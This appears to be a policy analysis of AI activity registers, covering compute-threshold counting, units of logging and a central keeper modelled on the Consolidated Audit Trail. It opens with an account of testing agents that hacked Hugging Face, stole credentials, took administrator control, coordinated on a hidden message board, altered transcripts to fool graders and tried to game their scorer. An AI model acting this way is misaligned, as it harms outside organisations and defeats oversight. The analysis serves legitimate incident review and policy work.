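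### Two logs of one attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack through its own security monitoring, which uses an AI model to separate real problems from noise in its alerts, and cut the agents off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the company recorded in a log of more than 17,000 events. The company analysed the log with its own AI agents, which took hours rather than days to produce a timeline and a list of the credentials involved. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the system or who was running it. The company reported the attack to the police.

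The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests and began stopping them about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials when OpenAI asked about them, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

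OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls that account the part of the story that Hugging Face couldn't supply.

The match was partly luck. OpenAI reports that the activity behind the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

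Hugging Face's records also helped establish the extent of the damage. On 16 July the company was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account, according to which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

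### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's records show signs of trouble months before the July attack. According to its report, agents first wrote a file to an internal software store on 20 April and first left a message there for other agents on 12 May. On 26 May, a log of outgoing web traffic recorded an agent writing to a Hugging Face repository with another user's credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. Around the same time, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

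On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders found that ExploitGym agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

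People read the alerts and partly understood them, but what they learned didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests for good.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed transcripts of millions of stored runs and found that cheating, and probing of systems outside the task, had increased while it was training the main model involved. The evidence had existed for weeks or months. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight, but it's plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

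OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, but the agent did not try to do so in any of them.

### What the outside investigators could read

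OpenAI let three researchers examine the evidence. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits.

Their two main records were a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covered one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

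OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample can't show how common the behaviour was, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. OpenAI later used a simpler rule, selecting agents that had used the board, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

To test how complete this set was, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor would do much the same with a mail gateway's log, looking for each of its entries in the record being checked. Here, though, the operator supplied both records, so the test could reveal accidental gaps but not a deception that was consistent across both.

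Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's machine had reset and lost its recent history. The agents had also exchanged some messages outside the transcripts. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The researchers could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

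OpenAI also set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before 7 July, and none of the board's messages from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps, but they could not check this.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. An operator's log of its own interventions might have shown the cause, but a register limited to agents' actions wouldn't include those interventions.

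### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent made the record show a different command from the one that ran. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents were preparing to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they can't rule out better-hidden alterations.

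OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The researchers published their report the same day without having seen OpenAI's, and neither report explains the difference. The two reports may refer to different logs, so a regulator who received "the transcript" would need to know which log it was.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable because agents could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held the board and obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the board, because they saw several attempts to edit or delete messages but none that worked. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July, when changing it would have been easiest.

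### Who can read this much?

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had used an innocent-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

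Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for its analysis, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An authority that collected agents' logs would need to have such a model ready before an incident.

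### An unsettled motive

The companies and the researchers disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

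An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. Some agents had no clear plan but expected to find something useful.

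These transcripts contain far more detail than any of the proposed registers would, but they still don't settle the question. They do make an honest misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task.

The researchers didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, because both questions were outside the agreed scope. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

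### How long discovery and disclosure took

Other cases took longer to come out. On 18 June, an agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The access came to light in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents going back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May.

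| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between OpenAI's agents, 12 May | OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face, 20 July | 69 days |
| Alert that leads responders to the message board, 27 June | OpenAI begins shutting down ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | 2 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
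| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | Government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |
| Earliest Anthropic breach, April | Anthropic's disclosure, July | About 3 months |
| Google's test, May | Google's confirmation, September | About 4 months |

The shortest delay is the only one that ended because a victim was watching its own systems. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and the victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company with good monitoring. But a victim has a strong reason to read its logs quickly, while a developer running thousands of tests may not know which ones need attention.

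The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed 122 runs and kept the record itself, so it didn't have to wait for a developer to search its files or decide what to release. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the institute as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. But an outside body can keep such records only for tests it runs or watches, so this approach would have revealed nothing about the July attack, which began in OpenAI's internal tests.

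### What a central register would have changed

Requiring OpenAI to send every transcript to a central register would probably have changed nothing by itself, because someone would still have had to read them. The outside researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. At the same rate, reading 20,000 transcripts would cost $6 million, for about a week of one company's testing. Routine screening would cost much less than a full investigation, but the authority would be repeating work that OpenAI could have done sooner.

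A duty to report alerts might have achieved more. The 27 June alert was a single event, and people had already worked out roughly what it meant. With a 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's coming law, the authority would have known by 30 June, 11 days before the attack. California's usual 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. But it's doubtful that either law would have covered an event that hadn't yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. A report would also have helped only if the authority took the alert more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. The 26 May log entry would have been more useful for warning Hugging Face, since it named that company's platform.

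The authority could also have used the register to match the two companies' logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before the companies compared their findings. If both had filed network names, outside accounts and fingerprints of the credentials involved, the authority might have found the connection by searching for any of them. This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents got deeper into its own systems.

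Other parties could also have been told sooner. From 9 July, the agents were using the outside storage account and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July, and OpenAI had identified the storage account by 20 July. A register could have shortened these delays only if its entries listed the outside systems that agents contacted and someone checked the list every day.

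In the Medicare case, the access went undiscovered for 44 to 74 days, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the government knew. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required someone to read the agent's log or compare it with the portal's visitor records, if the portal kept any. The dates in the Anthropic and Google cases don't separate the time before discovery from the time before disclosure, so it's unclear whether the companies found the incidents late and needed better monitoring, or found them early and waited, which a reporting deadline would have addressed.

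## What counts as one entry when AI activity is continuous?

A reporting deadline or a search for matching entries works only if everyone agrees on what one entry describes. Most registers list things that are easy to count, such as cars, plots of land or companies. AI activity has few such units. A developer can keep changing a model for years after first training it, and an agent can start copies of itself, stop overnight and carry on the next day. The choice of unit affects what a register can verify, because an operator may be able to stay below a threshold just by dividing its work into smaller entries.

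### When does a model cross a threshold?

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining, which usually takes most of the compute, trains the model to predict the text in a huge collection. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning then improve its skills and shape its behaviour. The developer may also merge the model with another, distil it into a smaller one, or update it every few weeks after release.

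Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. It then releases the model and updates it once a week for 20 weeks, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP each time. A register with one entry per job would have 23 entries, all well below the threshold, even though together they come to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

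The date on which the model reaches the threshold depends on what the law counts:

| What counts | Total at release | When the total reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| All training, synthetic data and updates | 1.1 × 10^26 | Before release |
| The same without synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 | After 5 weeks of updates |
| The same without reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | After 10 weeks |
| Pretraining and updates only | 6 × 10^25 | After 20 weeks |
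| Each job on its own | 6 × 10^25 (the largest) | Never |

Real rules have differed in much the same way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. Fine-tuning probably does count in the EU, because the AI Act's preamble lists it with pretraining and synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

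*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes that in doubtful cases computation should count if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The computation used to generate most synthetic data would then not count, since a developer could reuse the data to train a different model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports counting it. Under their test, the developer in the example would reach the threshold five weeks after release instead of before it.

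They would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20% of the total. They argue that compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten, so a 20% error hardly matters. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold. In the example, though, synthetic data makes up 18% of the total at release, and leaving it out moves the model from above the threshold to below it. An authority could still ask for the omitted figures, but it would need a reason to suspect they mattered.

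### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as one model from the start of its large pretraining run. Anything the same developer later does to it, before or after release, counts as part of that model. The 20 weekly updates would therefore add to a single total instead of creating 20 new models.

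As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Developers don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, or the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

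Developers must estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it's below, they must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so every figure in the example would have to be divided by ten to apply here. A developer that planned all three stages before release would then expect to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and would have to notify the Commission even though no single stage reached the threshold.

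This removes most of the benefit of splitting up the work, but it leaves some doubt about updates made after release. The Act's preamble refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", whereas the European Commission expects developers to keep monitoring compute after release. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

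The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, but the developer's estimate may be off by 30%. A developer that had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith report 8.5 × 10^24 and conclude it was below the threshold. That error is larger than the compute for 12 weekly updates in the scaled-down example. Some error is unavoidable. Erben and colleagues compared two common methods of estimating compute, one based on chips and running time and the other on the model's size and training data, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates.

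The timing of notification is harder to set when training has no planned end. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the authority when it commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If synthetic data didn't count in the example, the model would be five weeks from the threshold at release. The developer would then have to notify the authority when it decided on the weekly updates if the set period were six months, but could wait until it had made the first update if the period were four weeks.

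### Following a model's ancestry

The Commission treats changes differently when another company makes them. As an indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside company making the same weekly updates would pass it in the 19th week if its updates counted as one modification, but the guidelines don't specify whether they do.

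If the outside company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The company would pass this limit in its second week. The same updates can therefore trigger duties after two weeks or after 19, depending on what the original developer has disclosed.

The one-third rule is sensible for deciding who must write documentation, and the European Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. The rule is less useful for tracking how a model's training accumulates. If one company adds 30% to a model's training and another then adds 30% to the new total, neither takes on a developer's duties, although the model has had 69% more training than the original.

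A register could handle this by recording a model's ancestry. Each entry would contain one fingerprint of the weights that training started from and one of the weights it produced. A verifier could then follow the links back to the first training run and add up the compute, regardless of who did the training.

Merged models have more than one ancestor, so the verifier has to avoid counting shared work twice. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, trains one copy with a further 3 × 10^25 and another with a further 2 × 10^25, and then merges the two copies. Erben and colleagues would count the shared pretraining once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting it twice would give 1.7 × 10^26.

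Erben and colleagues are less strict when a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a larger one. They would count only the largest model's compute, because combining models adds less capability than the total compute implies. The Commission's rule for integrating existing weights suggests counting all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could use their method to hide compute, but say they have seen no evidence that this is becoming common. A register that listed all ten models would let an authority apply either rule.

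A distilled model doesn't inherit the larger model's weights, so inherited weights can't link the two in a register. The Commission also leaves the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. The smaller model's entry should therefore name the model it learned from, even if the law doesn't add their compute together. Otherwise a very capable model could appear in the register with a small compute total and no record of the larger model.

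### Where training and inference overlap

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment resembles ordinary training.

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute for inference than for adjusting the model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so more than 99% of the compute went to inference. If the developer in the example had the same ratio and counted only the adjustments, it would count about 6 × 10^22 of its 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play as well,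 because its value for training depends on the model's current state.

Inference that serves users doesn't count towards the European and American training thresholds, but it can use a lot of compute. For a typical large language model, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with about six for training. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters processes 10 trillion tokens a day for its users. That takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP a day. In ten days the developer would use 10^26 FLOP, none of which would count towards the thresholds.

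This matters because inference does more than spread existing capabilities to more users. A model can also solve harder problems when it reasons for longer, and a developer could use that extra computing privately for research or cyberattacks. Scher and Thiergart think international agreements may eventually have to cover inference and later stages of training too.

A computation can also change category after it finishes. A model might answer a million customers' questions in March, and in May the developer might select the best answers to train the next version. The Commission counts inference that generates private training data, including discarded samples, but its example concerns data made for training. It's unclear whether all the March answers would count, only the selected ones, or none. An entry that recorded only "inference" or "training" might have to change, while one that recorded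 the amount of computing, the model and where the outputs went would remain correct however the courts ruled.

A physical limit could make the distinction easier to check. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. A verifier could inspect the cables instead of classifying every job. The limit wouldn't settle how to count reinforcement learning, though, since the chips that generate attempts also send out mostly text.

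Putting obligations on inference would require new kinds of checks. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. That finding assumes the company cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

### How many agents, and how many actions?

Agents are even harder to count than models. Suppose Alvarez asks an agent to prepare a market report. The agent starts ten sub-agents to read different sources, and two of those each start another. One sub-agent pauses overnight and resumes the next morning on a newer version of the model. All of them write to a shared notes file.

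A register could record this as one agent, because there is one task and one responsible person. It could also record 13 agents, because 13 copies of the program ran, or 14 if resuming counts as a new start. None of these counts is wrong, but a limit on the number of agents would mean little until the law defined how to count them.

The shared notes cause a different problem. If one sub-agent writes "the client prefers email" and another reads this and emails the client, the second agent's log shows the email but may not show why it was sent. In the July attack, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a common message board, and a separate entry for each agent would have hidden how much they were working together. Each agent's entry should therefore identify the original task, the agent that started this one, and any memory it shares with other agents.

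An "action" can mean at least three things: a tool call, a completed task, or an effect outside the operator's systems. If an agent runs one script that sends 500 emails, it has made one tool call and had 500 effects. If it makes 40 tool calls to book a flight, it has completed one task and had perhaps one lasting effect.

The choice of what to count greatly affects the number of entries. Anthropic has reported 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each made a tool call every ten seconds, a rate assumed here for illustration, they would make about 260 million calls a day. If a typical task took an hour, the same agents would complete 720,000 tasks a day. If one call in a thousand sent an email or changed something else outside the company, they would produce about 260,000 outside effects a day.

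Storing 260 million entries a day is affordable. At one kilobyte each, they would take up 260 gigabytes. Publishing fingerprints of the entries would cost about $6,000 a day at the price Bindschaedler and colleagues reported for their recorder. Examining the entries is harder. A program that wrongly flagged one entry in a million would raise 260 false alarms a day on this one platform.

Outside effects seem the best unit for most rules about agents. There are fewer of them, the rules are usually about them, and another organisation may have its own record of them. But they leave out failed attempts. A regulator would want to know about an agent that tried 50 passwords without success, even though the attempts had no lasting effect. A register could also count blocked and refused attempts as events.

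### An entry for every event

The most detailed register has an entry for each training run, email or request. EU legislators chose this approach for biometric searches, and most draft standards for agent logs use it too.

Recording each event as a separate entry suits the claim "A person approves every external email our agent sends", because a verifier can match each delivery with an approval. It could also support the claim that a model was "deployed only with its safeguards on", if an independent writer recorded every request and whether the filters ran. But a service that processes 10 trillion tokens a day would produce about 10 billion entries a day, assuming 1,000 tokens per request. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs.

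Separate entries are weak evidence on their own for the claim "We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP", as the example with 23 entries shows. Ansari found that none of the main threshold regimes has an independent technical way to check whether developers have split training across reporting boundaries. Links between entries help, but an operator could omit a link or give a false ancestor.

### Readings at fixed intervals

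An electricity company measures a customer's use by subtracting the previous meter reading from the current one, without recording each time the customer switches on a kettle. A compute register could work the same way, recording every hour or every week how many chip-hours each cluster had used since the last reading.

This method doesn't require anyone to decide when a training run starts or ends. The developer in the example could call its weekly updates 20 runs or one, and the total would stay the same. Cloud companies' billing records, which Heim and colleagues would use, are already readings of this kind. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting also depends on totals for a period. A site with 100,000 chips would produce 24 readings a day if it reported hourly as a whole, or 2.4 million if each chip reported separately.

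Interval readings are the strongest of the four methods for checking a training limit, but they don't show which model used the compute. A reading of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could come from one model above the threshold or 15 models far below it. The verifier needs the models' ancestry to tell these apart.

It also matters whether a reading is a running total of everything since the previous reading or a snapshot of one moment. A snapshot has to be taken at a random time, as in Shavit's scheme, because it shows nothing before or after that moment. A verifier that checked at one random moment each hour whether a model's filters were on would have only about an 8% chance of catching a single five-minute interruption.

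Comparing totals can show that some emails were sent without approval, but not which ones. Suppose a policy requires a separate approval for each email. If the mail company counts 4,000 deliveries in a day and an independent server counts 3,990 approvals, at least ten emails went out without approval. Equal totals would not prove that every email was approved, because a person might have approved an email that the agent never sent, and that unused approval would offset an unapproved email in the count.

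### An entry when something changes

A land register records the sale of a house but makes no daily entry while the owner stays the same. An AI register could similarly require an entry when a developer replaces a model's weights, switches off a filter, gives an agent a new tool, or adds another 10^25 FLOP to a model's total.

Recording only changes works well for the claim about safeguards, because safeguards stay the same until someone changes them. A company that served billions of requests might change its filters only a few times a week. But a long period without entries could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody reported a change. Regular confirmations and unannounced checks would help a verifier tell the difference.

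The law also has to define which changes are large enough. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. An assessor can measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to the same questions, or indirectly, by measures such as the amount of compute or data used in the modification. The Commission's one-third rule is an indirect measure. It's easy to apply, but it can miss a small amount of fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour a great deal.

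Gradual change is a problem for both approaches. Suppose a developer must file an entry when more than 5% of a model's answers to a fixed test change, and each weekly update changes 1%. If the developer compares each version only with the previous week's, it will never have to file. If it compares each version with the last one it registered, and the changes don't cancel out, it will have to file after about six weeks. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last one they registered.

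People can put a system to a new use without changing its weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of someone repurposing a low-risk system for a high-risk use, which can bring new legal duties. The think tank warns that such changes are especially hard to judge for agents, whose intended purpose is often unclear. An agent with access to email and a company's files might summarise reports one day and screen job applicants the next without any change to its software.

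### Registering the developer

A register could also avoid the problem by listing companies instead of their activity. New York's registration duty partly does this, but the state still uses a training threshold to decide which companies the law covers. A law could instead cover any company that owned or rented more than a certain number of chips, whatever it did with them.

The argument for this grows stronger as the boundaries between models become less clear. Erben and colleagues describe many of the difficulties in measuring training compute as problems of a "model-focused" approach, although they still recommend thresholds. The number of models is also growing. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would have passed the EU's threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. Such uncertainty makes it hard for an authority to plan its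 staffing. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The number of companies able to train such models is smaller and changes more slowly.

A list of developers can establish whom an inspector may question and who "we" refers to in "We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP", including subsidiaries and contractors. It can't verify any of the three test claims. The list would also cover a company that uses its models only internally, but a company could divide its work among legally separate firms, and the list would miss individuals who run open-weight models on their own machines.

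| Kind of entry | Training limit | Approved emails | Safeguards always on | Main loss | Supporters or examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event | Weak unless entries are linked and complete | Strong with independent records | Possible, with billions of entries | Activity without clear boundaries | EU biometric logs; draft standards for agent logs |
| Fixed intervals | Strong if the meter is independent | Can reveal a shortfall of approvals | Misses short interruptions | Which model or agent did what | Heim and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
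| Change of state | Useful for tracking a model's total | Shows which policy applied | Strong if someone checks for unreported changes | Small changes below the trigger | Pacchiardi and colleagues; the European Commission's one-third rule |
| Developer | Identifies who is making the claim | Identifies who must answer | Identifies who must answer | All information about the activity | New York's registration duty, in part |

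A good register would probably use all four methods, each for a different purpose. In the example with 23 entries, hourly readings would show that the developer's chips had done 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Entries for each new set of weights would show that all of it went into one model. For agents, the operator could record each outside effect and blocked attempt separately, and report ordinary tool calls only as hourly totals. On the platform with 30,000 agents, that would reduce 260 million daily entries to a few hundred thousand, if blocked attempts were about as common as outside effects.

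## Should one central body hold the records, and what would make operators file them?

Someone has to hold the records, even if one platform produces only a few hundred thousand entries a day, and operators need a reason to file them. A single central body could compare entries from every operator, but it might also end up holding all their secrets.

### What a central keeper could find

Suppose a developer trains a model at four cloud providers in turn, moving the saved weights from one to the next and using 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each. The model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but each provider's records show a customer far below a threshold of 10^26. Ansari points out that billing records cover only one provider at a time, and describes a proposal for each provider to set warnings at certain fractions of the threshold. With a warning at a quarter of the threshold, all four providers would notice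 this customer, but none would if the developer split the same training evenly across eight. A central body that held every provider's totals could add them up and find that the model had passed the threshold.

American regulators have the same problem with share trading. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must identify themselves to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and brokers must watch for customers who haven't. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) quotes an objection that this monitoring is ineffective because a broker can't see what its customer trades through other brokers.

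A central keeper could also match different parties' records, which might have connected OpenAI's agents with the attack on Hugging Face a few days sooner. It could also notice when an operator stops filing its hourly readings. For that it needs a list of who should be filing, and an operator that never registered wouldn't be on it.

### A central register of share trading

The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is probably the closest working example of a central action register. It covers every order for American shares and listed options, from the customer's instruction through each transfer, change and cancellation to the trade. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it. The system links the two reports under one identifier, so if the broker leaves out its report, the exchange's report has no match. Before the CAT, regulators had to join records from separate systems,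 which was slow and prone to error, partly because the records didn't always have a field in common.

In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day, compared with the 58 billion forecast in the 2016 plan. The 260 million daily tool calls in the earlier example of 30,000 agents would add less than 0.05% to the 2024 daily load.

The SEC originally expected the system to cost about $56 million a year. The 2025 budget was $248 million, and cuts have brought the 2026 budget down to $156 million. Even at $248 million, the system costs only about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, the 260 million tool calls would cost about $420 a day. That rate covers only storing and linking short entries in a standard format, not reading agents' transcripts.

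In December 2022 the SEC used CAT data to uncover a scheme in which a trader repeatedly bought and sold ahead of large orders from an associate's employer, making at least $47 million, according to the SEC's *Notice of a Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions* (2026). Investigators also use the CAT to look for spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they go through. The older system for requesting brokers' records can't show spoofing because it covers only completed trades.

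It took twelve years from the SEC's rule in 2012 to a complete system in July 2024.

### Who may see the names?

The original plan called for storing customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. One industry group argued that collecting personal data this way violated the constitutional right to privacy. A class action also challenged the whole system's constitutionality. A judge put the case on hold in July 2025 while reporting continued, according to the law firm Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*.

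The SEC removed the personal data in stages between 2020 and January 2026. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This moved some of the risk to the brokers' replies. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

The keeper's own staff might also misuse the data. The SEC has asked the public how to stop an official from using the CAT to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

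A register with full AI entries would be an even more tempting target, because it could contain developers' training methods and people's emails, purchases and medical questions. A foreign intelligence service could steal every leading developer's secrets in one break-in, and an official with access could see which company was about to overtake another.

Control of the CAT is also in dispute. Its 29 owners are the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body. Each owner has one vote. In October 2025, when there were 27 votes, four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of them. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025, as reported in Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*.

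In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money appropriated by Congress. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had asked for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The proposed rule would also limit use of the data to authorised staff for regulatory purposes, according to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*. The rule isn't final, and brokers and exchanges must keep reporting in the meantime.

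In March the SEC (2026) allowed the CAT's owners to save money by deleting data more than three years old. That would suit an AI register badly, because a verifier tracing a model's ancestry may need older entries.

### Filing hashes instead of records

A middle course, which Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centre traffic, leaves the records with the operator. For an agent register, it could work like this:

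1. The operator writes an entry, adds a long random number, and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. It files the hash with the keeper, who notes when it arrived. The operator stores the entry and the random number.
3. Months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, either at random or because of a tip or an incident.
4. The operator delivers the matching entries and random numbers to a secure facility, which recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing has changed.
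5. The facility checks the entry against the rule and tells the verifier only whether it passed.

Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that storing even all of a data centre's traffic would cost a negligible fraction of the cost of the data centre itself.

The random number is there because some entries are easy to guess. The older internet standard, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a keeper who had a plain hash of one could identify the address by hashing them all and comparing the results.

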